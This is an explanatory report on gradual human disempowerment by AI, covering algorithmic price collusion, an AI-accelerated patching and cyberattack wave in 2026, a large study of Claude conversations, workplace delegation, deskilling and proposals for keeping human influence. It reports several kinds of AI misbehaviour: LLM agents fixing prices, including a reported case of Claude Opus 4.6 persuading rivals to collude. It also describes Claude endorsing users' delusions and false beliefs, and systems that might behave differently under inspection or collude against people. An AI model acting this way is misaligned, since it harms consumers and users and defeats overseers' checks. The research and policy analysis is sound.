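Slower automated competition may cost the public more. Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu studied German petrol stations, which began using pricing software widely in 2017. German stations must report every price change to the authorities, so the researchers had excellent price data, but they had no list of the stations that used the software.

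They therefore looked for stations that suddenly began to change prices more often, by different amounts, or more quickly after a rival did. They counted a station as a user of the software if at least two of these changed at about the same time. Stations may buy the software because of local conditions that also affect their profits, so the researchers used how widely each brand had adopted it to predict which of the brand's stations would have it.

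The 2020 version of the study gives these changes in average margins, the difference between what drivers pay and what the fuel costs the station:

| Stations | Change in margin after adoption |
|---|---|
| No competitor nearby | None |
| At least one competitor nearby | +9% |
| Two competing stations, one of which adopts | None |
| Two competing stations, both of which adopt | +28% |

If the software simply predicted demand better, stations without competitors (first row) should have earned more from it too. They did not, so the software seems to have weakened competition. Margins in the two-station markets also took about a year to rise, possibly because the programs, or the people adjusting them, gradually learned not to undercut each other. For a station with a margin of 8 cents a litre, a 28% increase is a little over 2 cents.

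Recent experiments show similar behaviour in newer systems. In a 2025 working paper, Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated traders that learn by trial and error. The traders never communicated, yet they came to earn more than competition should allow. In some markets they learned to punish any trader that competed too hard. In others they all wrongly learned to avoid aggressive trading after it had gone badly a few times.

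Agents built on language models can do this too, and their instructions affect the prices they set. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had pairs of these agents set prices in competition with each other, and both charged more than competitors normally would. Prices were lower when the researchers told the agents that undercutting a rival usually increases sales. In February 2026 the testing company Andon Labs reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to do whatever it took to make money in a simulated vending machine business, had persuaded its competitors to fix prices.

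These results complicate Critch's production web, in which competition forces every company to become more efficient until nothing is left over for people. The petrol stations moved towards less competition, and drivers paid more. In both cases, nobody needed to intend the outcome. That is a problem for competition authorities, which usually look for an agreement. They have had more success where companies share information. In November 2025, the US Justice Department proposed a settlement with RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. It would stop the company from training that software on competitors' confidential data less than a year old.

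### The rush to patch software in 2026

Unlike stock trading, computer security has no daily close and no exchange that can halt activity. AI has made it much easier to find flaws in software, including decades-old ones. The Record reported that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had warned organisations to expect a "patch wave", a rush of updates to repair these flaws.

In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Martin (2026) quotes the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, as saying that major companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a month.

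Attackers can use AI more freely than defenders can. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports the reasoning of Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC. An attacker's program can immediately detect whether an attack has worked, and a failed attempt does the attacker little harm. Defenders seldom get such a clear signal, and they work on systems that people are using. A bad update can cut off a company's staff just as an attack would. Chismon therefore thinks that a person must weigh and take responsibility for each defensive action, which slows the defence.

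As late as 3 November, experts had seen no rise in attacks to match the number of flaws being found. Three weeks later, the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) described a rise that had begun in September. The two assessments may differ partly because victims take time to discover and report attacks. If so, the newest figures will usually understate the number of attacks.

The journalist Derek Johnson (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* that the effects on victims ranged from outages to attackers gaining control of systems. But the NCSC found nothing new in the weaknesses attackers exploited, and thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. The attacks were also easy to detect, though Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the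 agency warned this may not last.

"Preventable" is less reassuring than it sounds, since organisations had years to fix these weaknesses and did not, often because nobody was exploiting them. An old server that was a small risk when attackers had to search by hand becomes a large one when searching takes almost no effort. However, much of the danger comes from a backlog of unfixed weaknesses, which can shrink. Johnson cites Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director at the US National Security Agency (NSA), who compared the situation to a forest fire that does great damage but clears undergrowth that would have fuelled the next one.

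### What Japan's breach reports measure

Japan has unusually good figures, because companies must report leaks of personal data to a regulator within three to five days of discovering them. *Double Trouble* (2026), by the staff of Nippon.com, and Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) give the regulator's counts of unauthorised access:

| Period in 2026 | Reports | Average per day |
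|---|---|---|
| April to June | Under 200 a month | Under 7 |
| September | 303 | 10 |
| 1–16 October | 830 | 52 |

Reports came in about five times as fast in early October as in September. The total since April had reached 2,094, compared with 1,256 in the whole previous financial year. Many of the incidents are thought to involve AI, but the regulator's figures do not count these separately.

One successful attack can produce many reports, because many companies use the same outside services. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) describes a breach on 13 November of KARTE, a service run by the company Plaid, that affected about 2,200 companies. If each of them had filed a report, that one attack would have produced more reports than the regulator had counted since April.

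The research firm behind that article's figures counts cases differently. It found 237 in November, 52 of which came through outside services. Until the summer, fewer than ten a month had come that way. These cases are closer to Critch's worry about tightly coupled systems than the headline numbers are. Sharing a service saves every customer money and may well give small companies better security than they could manage alone, but it also means that one failure can affect all of them.

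The often repeated total of 260 million people, twice Japan's population, needs similar care. Xinhua notes that it counts many people more than once. But the total also leaves out banks and telephone companies, so the true number could be higher.

### The outages of November 2026

A series of failures in one week of November made many people suspect a coordinated attack. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, an Associated Press report, set out what happened:

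- On 11 November, Microsoft's email and other office services failed around the world. The company traced this partly to a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun installing in the summer.
- On 13 November, a fault in the Federal Aviation Administration's network kept flights across the United States on the ground for more than four hours, the longest such stop in 25 years.
- On 16 November, a software bug delayed payments at the bank JPMorgan Chase, and United Airlines had an outage of its own.
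- On 17 November, Apple, the hotel company Marriott and the NSA all had systems go down.

The government and the companies denied that these outages were linked or that an attack had caused any of them, and there was no evidence of either. Microsoft added that AI had not caused its failure. In a separate incident, an attack breached an unclassified CIA system.

Only the NSA's outage has been publicly linked to AI. In October, AI had helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems had failed to restart after the flaws were patched, and that this had happened at the NSA. The agency called the outage routine maintenance.

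More patching can cause more outages even if no patch is riskier than before. Suppose each update has a 0.5% chance of causing a serious outage. An organisation that installs 100 updates a year has a 39% chance of at least one serious outage. If it has to install 300, the chance is 78%. These numbers are invented. Nobody has published the real ones for 2026, so we cannot tell whether the November outages were part of such a trend or bad luck.

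### Whether fixes create more work than they remove

Software offers a rough measure of how often one fix makes another necessary. In 2011, Zuoning Yin and colleagues examined repairs to four large operating systems, including Linux, and found that at least 15–24% of those they sampled were faulty and affected users. If every faulty repair needs one more repair, which is faulty equally often, then 100 original flaws take between 118 and 132 repairs in total, which is considerable but finite extra work.

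This is the quantity *r* in the argument about controls on controls, and here it is well below 1. The measurement is limited because people wrote those repairs, usually without a deadline set by attackers, and the researchers could count only the faults that somebody had found. AI might write repairs faster and less carefully than people do, or check them better. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told the Associated Press that AI was not quite as good at fixing flaws as at exploiting them.

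A bad fix can also do far more harm than the flaw it was meant to correct. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to its software that protects computers from attack. The update crashed about 8.5 million machines, grounded thousands of flights and forced hospitals to postpone operations. The company withdrew it after 78 minutes, but staff still had to repair many of the crashed machines by hand.

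CrowdStrike now sends updates to a small group of machines first. If it had started with 1% of them that day, about 85,000 would have crashed. But a gradual release also leaves the other 99% without the update's protection for longer, which matters more when attackers need only hours. AI has made this tradeoff harder by speeding up attacks, and adding more checks does not remove it.

### Why a halt works better in a market than on a network

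Market halts work because an exchange can stop every participant, lose little by doing so and cancel the worst trades afterwards. In computer security, no one can order the attackers to pause, switching off the victim's systems may be what an attacker wants, and nobody can recall stolen data. The success of the five-second halt is therefore poor evidence that people could stop other kinds of automated competition, unless someone has the authority to stop all sides at once.

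Security relies on other checks, including a person who approves each defensive action, but that check may not last. According to Futurescot, the NCSC hopes eventually to have some AI agents look for weaknesses while others detect and contain attacks at machine speed. Chismon acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to make such autonomous defence safe. But if attackers keep getting faster, organisations will be under pressure to use it anyway, just as companies in Critch's story stop waiting for their boards.

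On the evidence so far, added controls have lowered the danger in markets, after some bad first attempts. It is less certain whether the danger has fallen in computer security. Patching usually does more good than harm, since organisations would have avoided most of the attacks the NCSC saw if they had kept up with it. But defenders' work has grown along with attackers' abilities, and it is too early to tell whether the rush of 2026 will make software safer or only create more work.

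People lost privacy, time and money, including a couple of cents a litre on petrol, but none of this amounts to a drift towards conditions in which people could not live. In its annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to make attackers faster without changing their goals much. Most criminals want money, so they need victims who are alive and able to pay. This need protects victims in the same way that being needed protects factory workers.

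It protects people less well from an enemy state or from accidents in services they rely on. After criminals attacked a company that ran blood tests for London hospitals in 2024, one hospital trust found that the resulting delays had contributed to a patient's death. The NCSC said in *Cyber chief* (2026) that it expects AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. Water and electricity companies can often fall back on staff who open valves and throw switches by hand, but only while they still employ people who know how.

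## How far people have handed decisions to AI

Most figures on the work and personal decisions people have handed to AI measure how much people use AI or defer to it. Researchers have only begun to measure whether people could stop, which matters more for gradual disempowerment because someone who can take a task back has lost little by delegating it.

### Personal decisions in 1.5 million conversations

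The largest study, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, January 2026), examined 1,499,397 randomly chosen conversations that consumers had with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of its four authors worked at Anthropic at the time. The other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

Some researchers call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person has inaccurate beliefs about reality, makes value judgements that are not authentically their own, or acts in ways that do not fit their values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI system might convince this person that the forest is only scrubland, pressure them into putting economic needs first, or write a public comment for them that misstates their view.

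Under this definition, losing a skill does not by itself disempower someone. A sailor who relies on GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars is no less empowered. Taking advice does not disempower someone either, unless it leaves them with false beliefs or somebody else's values.

A transcript seldom shows what the user really values, so Sharma and colleagues mainly rated the *potential* for disempowerment as none, mild, moderate or severe. The potential for distorted beliefs is mild if Claude lets a mistaken statistic pass, and severe if it confirms a user's delusion about a government plot.

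Claude Haiku 4.5, a small AI model, first discarded conversations with little bearing on the question, such as routine programming. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated and summarized the remaining 110,233. To protect privacy, no researcher read the conversations.

| Finding | Share of all conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential for distorted beliefs | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 |
| Severe potential for distorted value judgements | Between 0.01% and 0.076% |
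| Severe potential for actions that do not fit the user's values | Between 0.01% and 0.076% |
| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |

Small percentages can still cover many people. If an assistant held 100 million conversations a day, 0.076% would come to 76,000 a day.

Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health, but in less than 1% of those about software, which made up roughly 40% of all use. It was more common among users who were in distress, emotionally attached to the AI or dependent on it.

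Users mostly asked for the responses Claude gave them. Some had Claude write their romantic messages word for word, sent them, and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Others described being watched or persecuted, and Claude agreed with them more and more emphatically. Claude endorsed falsehoods that users already suspected were true far more often than it invented them.

The rates are reported more precisely than the evidence supports. Sharma and colleagues compared Opus's ratings of 50 conversations with one person's. Opus chose the same level 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time, which is reasonable for common outcomes but not for rare ones. It rated about 1,140 of the 110,233 conversations as severe for distorted beliefs. If it wrongly gave that rating to one conversation in 200, about half of the severe ratings would be wrong, and a check of 50 conversations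 is too small to rule that out.

Other errors would lead to undercounting. In a separate test, Haiku discarded about 12% of the conversations that Opus would have flagged as moderate or severe. People who regret following Claude's advice may also never come back to say so. Sharma and colleagues therefore think their figures for actual harm are probably a lower bound, though they had only a handful of confirmed cases to use in checking for false alarms.

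### A rising trend, and users who liked it

Because Anthropic does not keep ordinary conversations for long, Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

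The rise began soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it unfolded over months, so the new models cannot fully explain it. A shift towards riskier subjects cannot fully explain it either, because the rate also rose within those subjects. The mix of people who leave ratings may also have changed. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations a month, of which 600 are complaints about bad code and 20 are disempowering. If better models halve the complaints, the disempowering share of rated conversations rises from 2% to 2.9%, even though people defer to AI no more than before.

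Users gave more thumbs up than average to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, and to those in which they had apparently come to believe something false. They gave fewer than average where they had acted against their own values, probably because many of them had noticed and regretted it. Ratings therefore give some warning of harm, but only if users recognise it.

Developers use such ratings in training, so simply rewarding what users liked would select for assistants that flatter people into false beliefs, much as Hendrycks fears. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's preference models, which predict what people will prefer and are used to help train assistants. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and had the preference model pick the best. Its choices were about as disempowering as the average answer.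 The preference model therefore favored disempowering answers less than the raw ratings suggest, but it did not select against them.

### The step from one conversation to a whole society

Sharma and colleagues link their findings to gradual disempowerment through competition at work. They expect people to compete first with teams of humans and AI assistants, and only later with AI systems working alone. If people in those teams defer to AI in ways that don't fit their values, and the teams still outperform people working without AI, more and more important work will stop reflecting what people care about.

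That is conjecture, because the study did not look at teams, the quality of their work or who won business from whom. The rates were highest in private life and lowest in software, where competition to use AI is probably strongest. Sharma and colleagues also suggest that small distortions build up over years, as when someone slowly loses their sense of self in a bad relationship, but they looked at each conversation separately and could not follow anyone over time.

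The low rates at work are not reassuring either. The definition almost guarantees them, because it doesn't count handing a technical task to AI as disempowerment. An accountant who passed every task to Claude and was dismissed a year later would count as fully empowered. Kulveit and colleagues worry mainly about this kind of loss, which Sharma and colleagues acknowledge could happen with or without situational disempowerment.

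### Employees who supervise AI

In the third quarter of 2026, 53% of US employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, and 16% said they used it daily, according to Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026). A quarter of US businesses use AI, and more than 60% of computing and publishing firms do, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). The Census share is lower partly because it counts every business equally, regardless of size.

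These surveys measure how often people use AI, but not how much they defer to it. A nurse who has AI tidy up a daily email and a loan officer who accepts every AI recommendation both count as daily users.

*Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026), a paper by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reports on interviews at more than 20 companies in health care, retail, finance and manufacturing between 2023 and 2025. Where the companies used generative AI, employees moved from doing a task to supervising it. Lawyers reviewed clauses that AI had found, and staff at an investment firm planned to edit proposals that AI had drafted from the firm's earlier ones.

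Machinists went through a similar change when computers began to run their mills. Armstrong and Shah note that such jobs vary widely. Operators in nuclear power stations have interesting, well-paid jobs, while jobs watching over automated factory machines often pay less and are harder to fill. The study found no consistent effect on the skills jobs require.

In October, EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) compared the MIT findings with gradual disempowerment and rightly called them narrower. Armstrong and Shah mostly interviewed managers at large, established companies, who may see less of how a tool affects a job than the people doing it. AI agents arrived only near the end of their research.

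The companies could still cancel AI projects or limit AI to part of a task, so they clearly had not lost control of how they used it. They shelved some applications, and after about a year of free spending, finance departments began to demand results. One technology company used AI to sort customers' questions but had an older, fully predictable program send the answers, because the company could not be sure what the AI would write.

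Layoffs would be a more direct sign that companies need people less. Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to the same Fortune article. This is about 5,000 a month, in a country where employers lay off or dismiss roughly 1.7 million people in a typical month. The count depends on the reasons companies give. Some may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, while others may use AI to avoid replacing people who leave, which isn't counted as a layoff.

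Hiring figures are just as hard to interpret. *Closing the AI Hype Gap* (Hamel and Zanini, 2026) describes a study led by Morgan Frank of the University of Pittsburgh, which found that hiring for entry-level jobs exposed to AI began to weaken in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released, and that nearly half of a 16% decline had happened by June 2023. Frank and colleagues think that higher interest rates and cuts at large technology companies are more likely causes than AI.

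People have delegated more to AI in software than almost anywhere else. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of its production code, but that a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, leaving about 12% that needed no human involvement, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The 88% includes changes where an engineer rewrote half the code and changes where an engineer only typed one sentence of instructions, so it could stay the same for years even if the human contribution shrank to almost nothing.

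### Whether people can take a task back

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts surviving humans as permanently disempowered only if they have lost both meaningful influence and any realistic means of ever regaining it. In ordinary delegation, people can still change the goals, the rules and who is in charge. By this standard, the figures on AI use and layoffs, however high, cannot establish a permanent loss.

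Several experiments have tested a small part of this by taking AI away. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people about a dozen fraction problems. Some people could use an AI assistant that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems. People who had used AI solved fewer of these than people who had never had it.

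The gap in the first experiment was partly an artefact of how Liu and colleagues screened participants. They excluded anyone who could not solve three of the early problems, but weak participants with AI could pass by copying its answers. When the researchers tested everyone beforehand in a second experiment, the gap shrank from 17 percentage points to six. Those who said they had mainly asked for answers did worst, solving 65%, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints. Participants chose how to use the AI, so this difference may have more to do with who they were than with how they used it.

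Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, found no evidence that using AI made people worse at working without it. They gave 1,174 adults in Argentina a business problem to solve, with or without AI, and then had them answer follow-up questions without it. The people who had used AI did no worse than the others, and the less educated among them did slightly better.

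Two differences in design may explain the conflict. Participants in Argentina could earn more by doing well, whereas Liu and colleagues paid the same for right and wrong answers, so their participants had little reason to keep trying. The follow-up questions in Argentina also tested what people had taken in from the problem they had just worked on, while Liu and colleagues set new problems, which is closer to resuming a job. Neither experiment lasted long enough to measure the loss of a skill that took years to learn.

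Two studies differ on whether doctors lose skill after working with AI. Both looked at colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel that could become cancer and AI can point them out on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors in Poland. After their clinics introduced AI, the doctors found growths less often in examinations without it. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway before, during and after a period with AI and found no significant loss of skill.

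| Study | Measure | Without earlier AI use | After AI use, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, first experiment | Fraction problems solved | 74% | 57% |
| Liu and colleagues, second experiment | Fraction problems solved | 77% | 71% |
| Budzyń and colleagues, experienced doctors | Examinations that found a precancerous growth | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, experienced doctors | Examinations that found a growth of at least 5 mm | 28.3% | 27.2% |
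| Pedersen and colleagues, less experienced doctors | Examinations that found a growth of at least 5 mm | 31.9% | 36.3% |

The two medical studies conflict less than they seem to. Allowing for chance, a fall from about 28% to 24% among experienced doctors would be consistent with both. The Polish study compared only three months before with three months after, so a change in the patients could also have caused the fall. In Norway, the apparent gain among less experienced doctors almost disappeared once Pedersen and colleagues accounted for which doctor had done each examination. The three doctors who had found the fewest growths at the start did few of the examinations in the last phase.

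People may also fail to notice when practising with AI has not helped them. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people who had practised with AI and then had to work without it had no reliable advantage over people who had practised alone, but they rated their own success higher.

In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026), researchers asked 11 heavy chatbot users in South Korea, most of them students, to give up chatbots for four working days. They excluded one for not following the rules. The other ten kept working, but they postponed some tasks, dropped others and accepted lower quality. Several felt the work was their own again. One said she would not have joined if she had had a programming assignment that week, because she had never done one without ChatGPT.

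Participants could stop using AI, but stopping put them at a disadvantage. One participant's professor had told him to use AI to get paperwork over with, and another participant thought that anyone who abstained was only hurting themselves. This pressure is much closer than a loss of skill to the mechanism Kulveit and colleagues describe, because a person may be able to do a job without AI and still need it to keep up with others.

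### Indicators of human influence

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of economic output, its role in major company decisions, how much cultural content it produces, and its use in making policy and law. As EconoTimes points out, they leave open what level should prompt action. A more basic difficulty is that all four would rise whether people were delegating work happily or losing the ability to take it back. Other observations could tell these apart:

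| Observation | If people can take the task back | If they no longer can |
|---|---|---|
| Someone plants mistakes in AI's work | Reviewers catch most of them | Reviewers approve them |
| The AI is unavailable for a week | Work slows and then recovers | Work stops, or nobody can tell whether it is right |
| One company returns to human staff | It pays more but survives | It loses its customers or finds nobody to hire |
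| A government restricts a use of AI | That use falls | Officials cannot enforce the rule without the AI |

Planting mistakes for reviewers to catch matters because a person can approve every decision without influencing any of them. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) describes how this could happen. Reviewing contracts drafted by AI takes judgement that people gain from drafting contracts themselves, and reviewers no longer get that practice. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues argued in August 2026 that constant requests for approval may also wear down reviewers' attention. Airports already guard against lapses in attention by occasionally showing baggage screeners fake images of weapons.

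Agents make reviewing harder still. Passi and Singh (2026) write in *The Oversight Fallacy* that a user who gives an agent a goal also lets it decide how to get there, and that a small mistake can spread through many systems before anyone looks. Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026) argue in *Human-Centric AI Requires a Minimum Viable Level of Human Understanding* that existing oversight rules do not specify how much people must still understand to check AI's work or step in.

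ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for about four weeks in 2023 after the privacy regulator restricted it, which created a brief natural experiment in working without AI. In the first version of their study, the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italian programmers' output on the website GitHub fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. Use of tools for getting around the block also rose, so some programmers may have recovered by going back to ChatGPT. They had also used it for only a few months, and a similar block today would be a much harder test of whether they can work without it.

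Such tests need repeating, because people's ability to take over from AI can decline without anyone noticing. A hypothetical company has 100 people who can do a job without AI and needs 40 of them to get through an outage. If a tenth of those remaining leave each year and the company trains nobody new, it will have 43 after eight years and 39 after nine. It could pass a yearly drill for eight years and fail the ninth. The loss would still be reversible if some of the 39 were willing to teach and the company could survive while others learned.

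## Proposals for keeping human influence

How people would prevent a gradual loss of control depends on what they think causes it. Landry, Ellen and Petillo believe that nothing could keep self-sufficient machines within safe limits, so they would never build such machines. Hendrycks believes that competition rewards selfish AI, so he would change what it rewards. Kulveit and colleagues believe that institutions serve people because institutions need people, so they look for ways to keep institutions responsive once that is no longer true.

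Each remedy relies on an agreement that somebody could profit from breaking.

| Proposal | What people would have to agree on | Who could break the agreement | What they would gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never build self-sufficient general AI (Landry, Ellen and Petillo) | A permanent, worldwide limit, and where it lies | Any country or large company with enough chips and electricity | Labour that never strikes, and perhaps a military lead |
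| Shape AI systems' motives, constrain their actions and reward cooperation (Hendrycks) | Common safety standards and inspections | Developers who sell less restricted systems, and their customers | Lower costs, and profits from harm that no inspector detects |
| Measure and limit AI's influence, and strengthen people's (Kulveit and colleagues) | Which decisions people must make, and how heavily to tax AI | Countries with looser rules and lower taxes | Investment, tax revenue and faster growth |

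### A permanent ban

Much of Petillo's advice is common among AI safety campaigners. Petillo says developers should not build what they do not understand, and should have to prove that a system is safe before they build it. While many alignment researchers want to slow AI down to gain time to make superintelligence safe, Petillo wants a permanent limit that regulators could adjust as scientists learned more but never remove.

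Such a ban would have to be almost as reliable as the control systems that Petillo thinks are impossible. If there were even a 1% chance each year that someone would break the ban and succeed, it would probably fail within a century. Its one advantage over controlling finished machines is that people can find an illegal project and cut off its electricity until the project can supply itself.

If self-sufficiency comes gradually, as Ellen expects, it might be hard to say when someone has broken the ban. A mine might automate its lorries, then their repair, then the ordering of spare parts, and each step would save money without creating a self-sufficient machine.

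Inspectors would therefore need a limit they could see. Governments could require that some essential stage, such as chip production, always have people on site. This could help keep factories roughly compatible with human bodies, which they are now partly because they need living workers. Hendrycks considers a similar idea, designing AI systems that work properly only if people are doing well, but warns that selection would eventually favor systems that get around this. A chip factory without staff would probably be cheaper to run, so a country that allowed one could undercut the rest.

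### Rewarding safe AI

Hendrycks doubts that good incentives alone would be enough. He tells the story of a dog in Paris that received a steak in 1908 for pulling a child out of the Seine. The dog rescued more children and got more steaks, until people realised it was pushing the children in.

He would therefore also build constraints into AI systems, such as an artificial "conscience" that blocks harmful actions, and have inspectors look for dangerous plans. But a product can pass an inspection by behaving differently than it does in normal use. Volkswagen sold cars with software that reduced their emissions during official tests but allowed higher emissions on the road.

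Hendrycks takes aviation regulation as a model for AI institutions. The US regulator must approve an aircraft's design before it enters service, and he cites a 95% fall in deaths in American commercial aviation over 20 years. But aviation regulators learned much of what they know from crashes, and he accepts that AI regulators would have to act before disasters happen.

He would also avoid giving AI systems legal rights for several decades, because rights would limit people's ability to decide which systems survive. A small country might still let AI systems own companies, much as Liberia and Panama register ships for foreign owners who want lighter rules. Other countries responded to such registries by inspecting foreign ships in their ports and detaining unsafe ones. Countries with large markets could likewise refuse AI products that fail their standards. This would work well as long as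 the sellers needed those markets, but it would have little effect on a production web whose companies sold only to one another.

### Limits, taxes and stronger citizens

Kulveit and colleagues propose requiring human oversight of critical decisions and restricting AI systems' ownership of property. They would also tax AI revenue progressively and spend some of the money on keeping people in important work. They regard such limits mostly as stopgaps, because companies have more reason to evade a rule the more profit it costs them. If only some countries adopted the limits, the richest economies might be those whose citizens had the least influence.

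Countries could undercut one another's taxes on AI. Suppose every country taxes AI profits at 20%, and a small country that hosts 1% of them cuts its rate to 5%. It collects more revenue if its share of the world's AI profits rises above 4%. More than 130 countries tried to end this kind of competition in 2021 by agreeing on a minimum corporate tax of 15%, but the United States later won an exemption for its multinationals from the main parts of the deal. A similar exemption would ruin an AI tax, since American companies dominate the industry.

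Redistribution has another drawback even if every country takes part, because people who live on government payments have less leverage over the government than people who fund it. Kulveit and colleagues therefore want to strengthen people's influence directly, with faster and more representative democratic processes, laws that people can understand, and AI delegates that argue for a person's interests. For example, a tenant's delegate might read a long planning application overnight and object before the deadline.

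A country could adopt these measures without waiting for others, so they are less vulnerable than a tax to defection by other countries. But a landlord might be able to afford a better AI delegate than a tenant, who might not notice if their own delegate argued badly. Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that more direct democracy would be enough, because it would leave governments more exposed to harmful changes in culture. They write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment.

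### Many competing systems or one dominant system

All these agreements are hard to keep because those who devote resources to safety can fall behind competitors who don't. A single controller would be one way to remove that pressure. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that competition could eventually eliminate much of what people value, and that preventing this might require a "singleton", a world order with one decision-making power at the top. A singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or an AI. Because it would have no rivals, it could devote as many resources to safety as it chose without losing customers or wars.

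Hendrycks prefers having many AI systems and proposes that they band together, with human help, against any that turn selfish, as citizens can unite against a would-be tyrant. He concedes that this would fail if one system became stronger than all the others combined, and that the systems might collude against people. Tyler Cowen also expects rival AI systems to restrain one another.

Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* argues for stopping the race to build superintelligence, because it finds the outcome unacceptable whether or not one side wins. It lists four ways the race could end: an agreement or outside force stops it, one side wins and stops the others, the racers destroy each other's ability to continue, or several of them reach superintelligence at about the same time. Rivals would have reason to attack a likely winner, because its AI would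 threaten them if it were under control and everyone if it were not. If nobody won, the racers would be building AI faster than they could learn to control it.

History gives some reason to doubt that the leader in AI must either crush its rivals or be attacked. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and did not go to war to stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb. But an AI lead might grow much faster than a nuclear one, giving rivals less time to get used to it.

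Limiting AI development to a single developer might reduce the risk of accidents but could also create a risk of tyranny. In a hypothetical case where ten developers each have an independent 1% chance of causing an irreversible disaster, the chance that at least one of them does is about 10%. A single developer with no competitors might reduce the risk of an accident to 0.1%, but if there is also a 10% chance that whoever controls the system becomes a permanent tyrant, people are no safer. According to Landry's theory, a single system would not end the competition either, because selection would continue among its parts.

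A compromise would be to give one authority power over a few dangerous activities and leave the rest to competition. A stock exchange can halt all trading without owning any of the shares. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear material in many countries but does not run their power stations. The weakness is that a determined government can refuse to take part. North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors in 2002 and tested a nuclear bomb four years later.

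### Military AI

An army that keeps people in charge may lose to one that does not, so military AI is the hardest test for any agreement. Hendrycks imagines commanders who are certain to lose a war without autonomous weapons but see a 10% chance of losing control of them, a risk many would take.

In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (June 2026), Fujimoto and Benz suggested that each nation might do best to insist that its adversaries keep human control of their military systems. A nation could want this even if it distrusted the enemy's officers, as long as it feared fully autonomous weapons more than it feared those officers.

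Keeping a person in charge of a military system can benefit both sides of a conflict. In September 1983, the Soviet early-warning system indicated that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged this to be a false alarm and did not report an attack to his superiors. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected off clouds.

The proposal makes good use of self-interest, but each side would be even better off if only its adversary kept people in charge. Some rulers would also have a domestic reason to cheat. A ruler who expects protests may prefer machines to soldiers who could refuse to fire on a crowd.

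Cheating would also be hard to detect. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors under a nuclear treaty measured the neutrons from warheads to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same. No similar measurement can establish who really makes the decisions in a command centre.

Signatures are weak evidence of human control, as Chin and colleagues illustrate with a marketing campaign. In May 2026, Starbucks Korea advertised a "Tank Day" on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre, with an offensive slogan that an AI tool had allegedly produced. Seven people had reportedly approved the campaign in four stages, some without opening the attachments, and staff later added the slogan without seeking approval again. An inspector who looked at the paperwork might well have concluded that people were in control.

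Fujimoto and Benz compare the problem of inspecting military AI to that of inspecting biological weapons. The 1972 convention that bans biological weapons still has no formal inspection system, partly because private companies do much of the research and the same work can serve medicine or war. Fujimoto and Benz expect military AI to be even harder to inspect, and propose research into monitoring the computing power that armies use for it.

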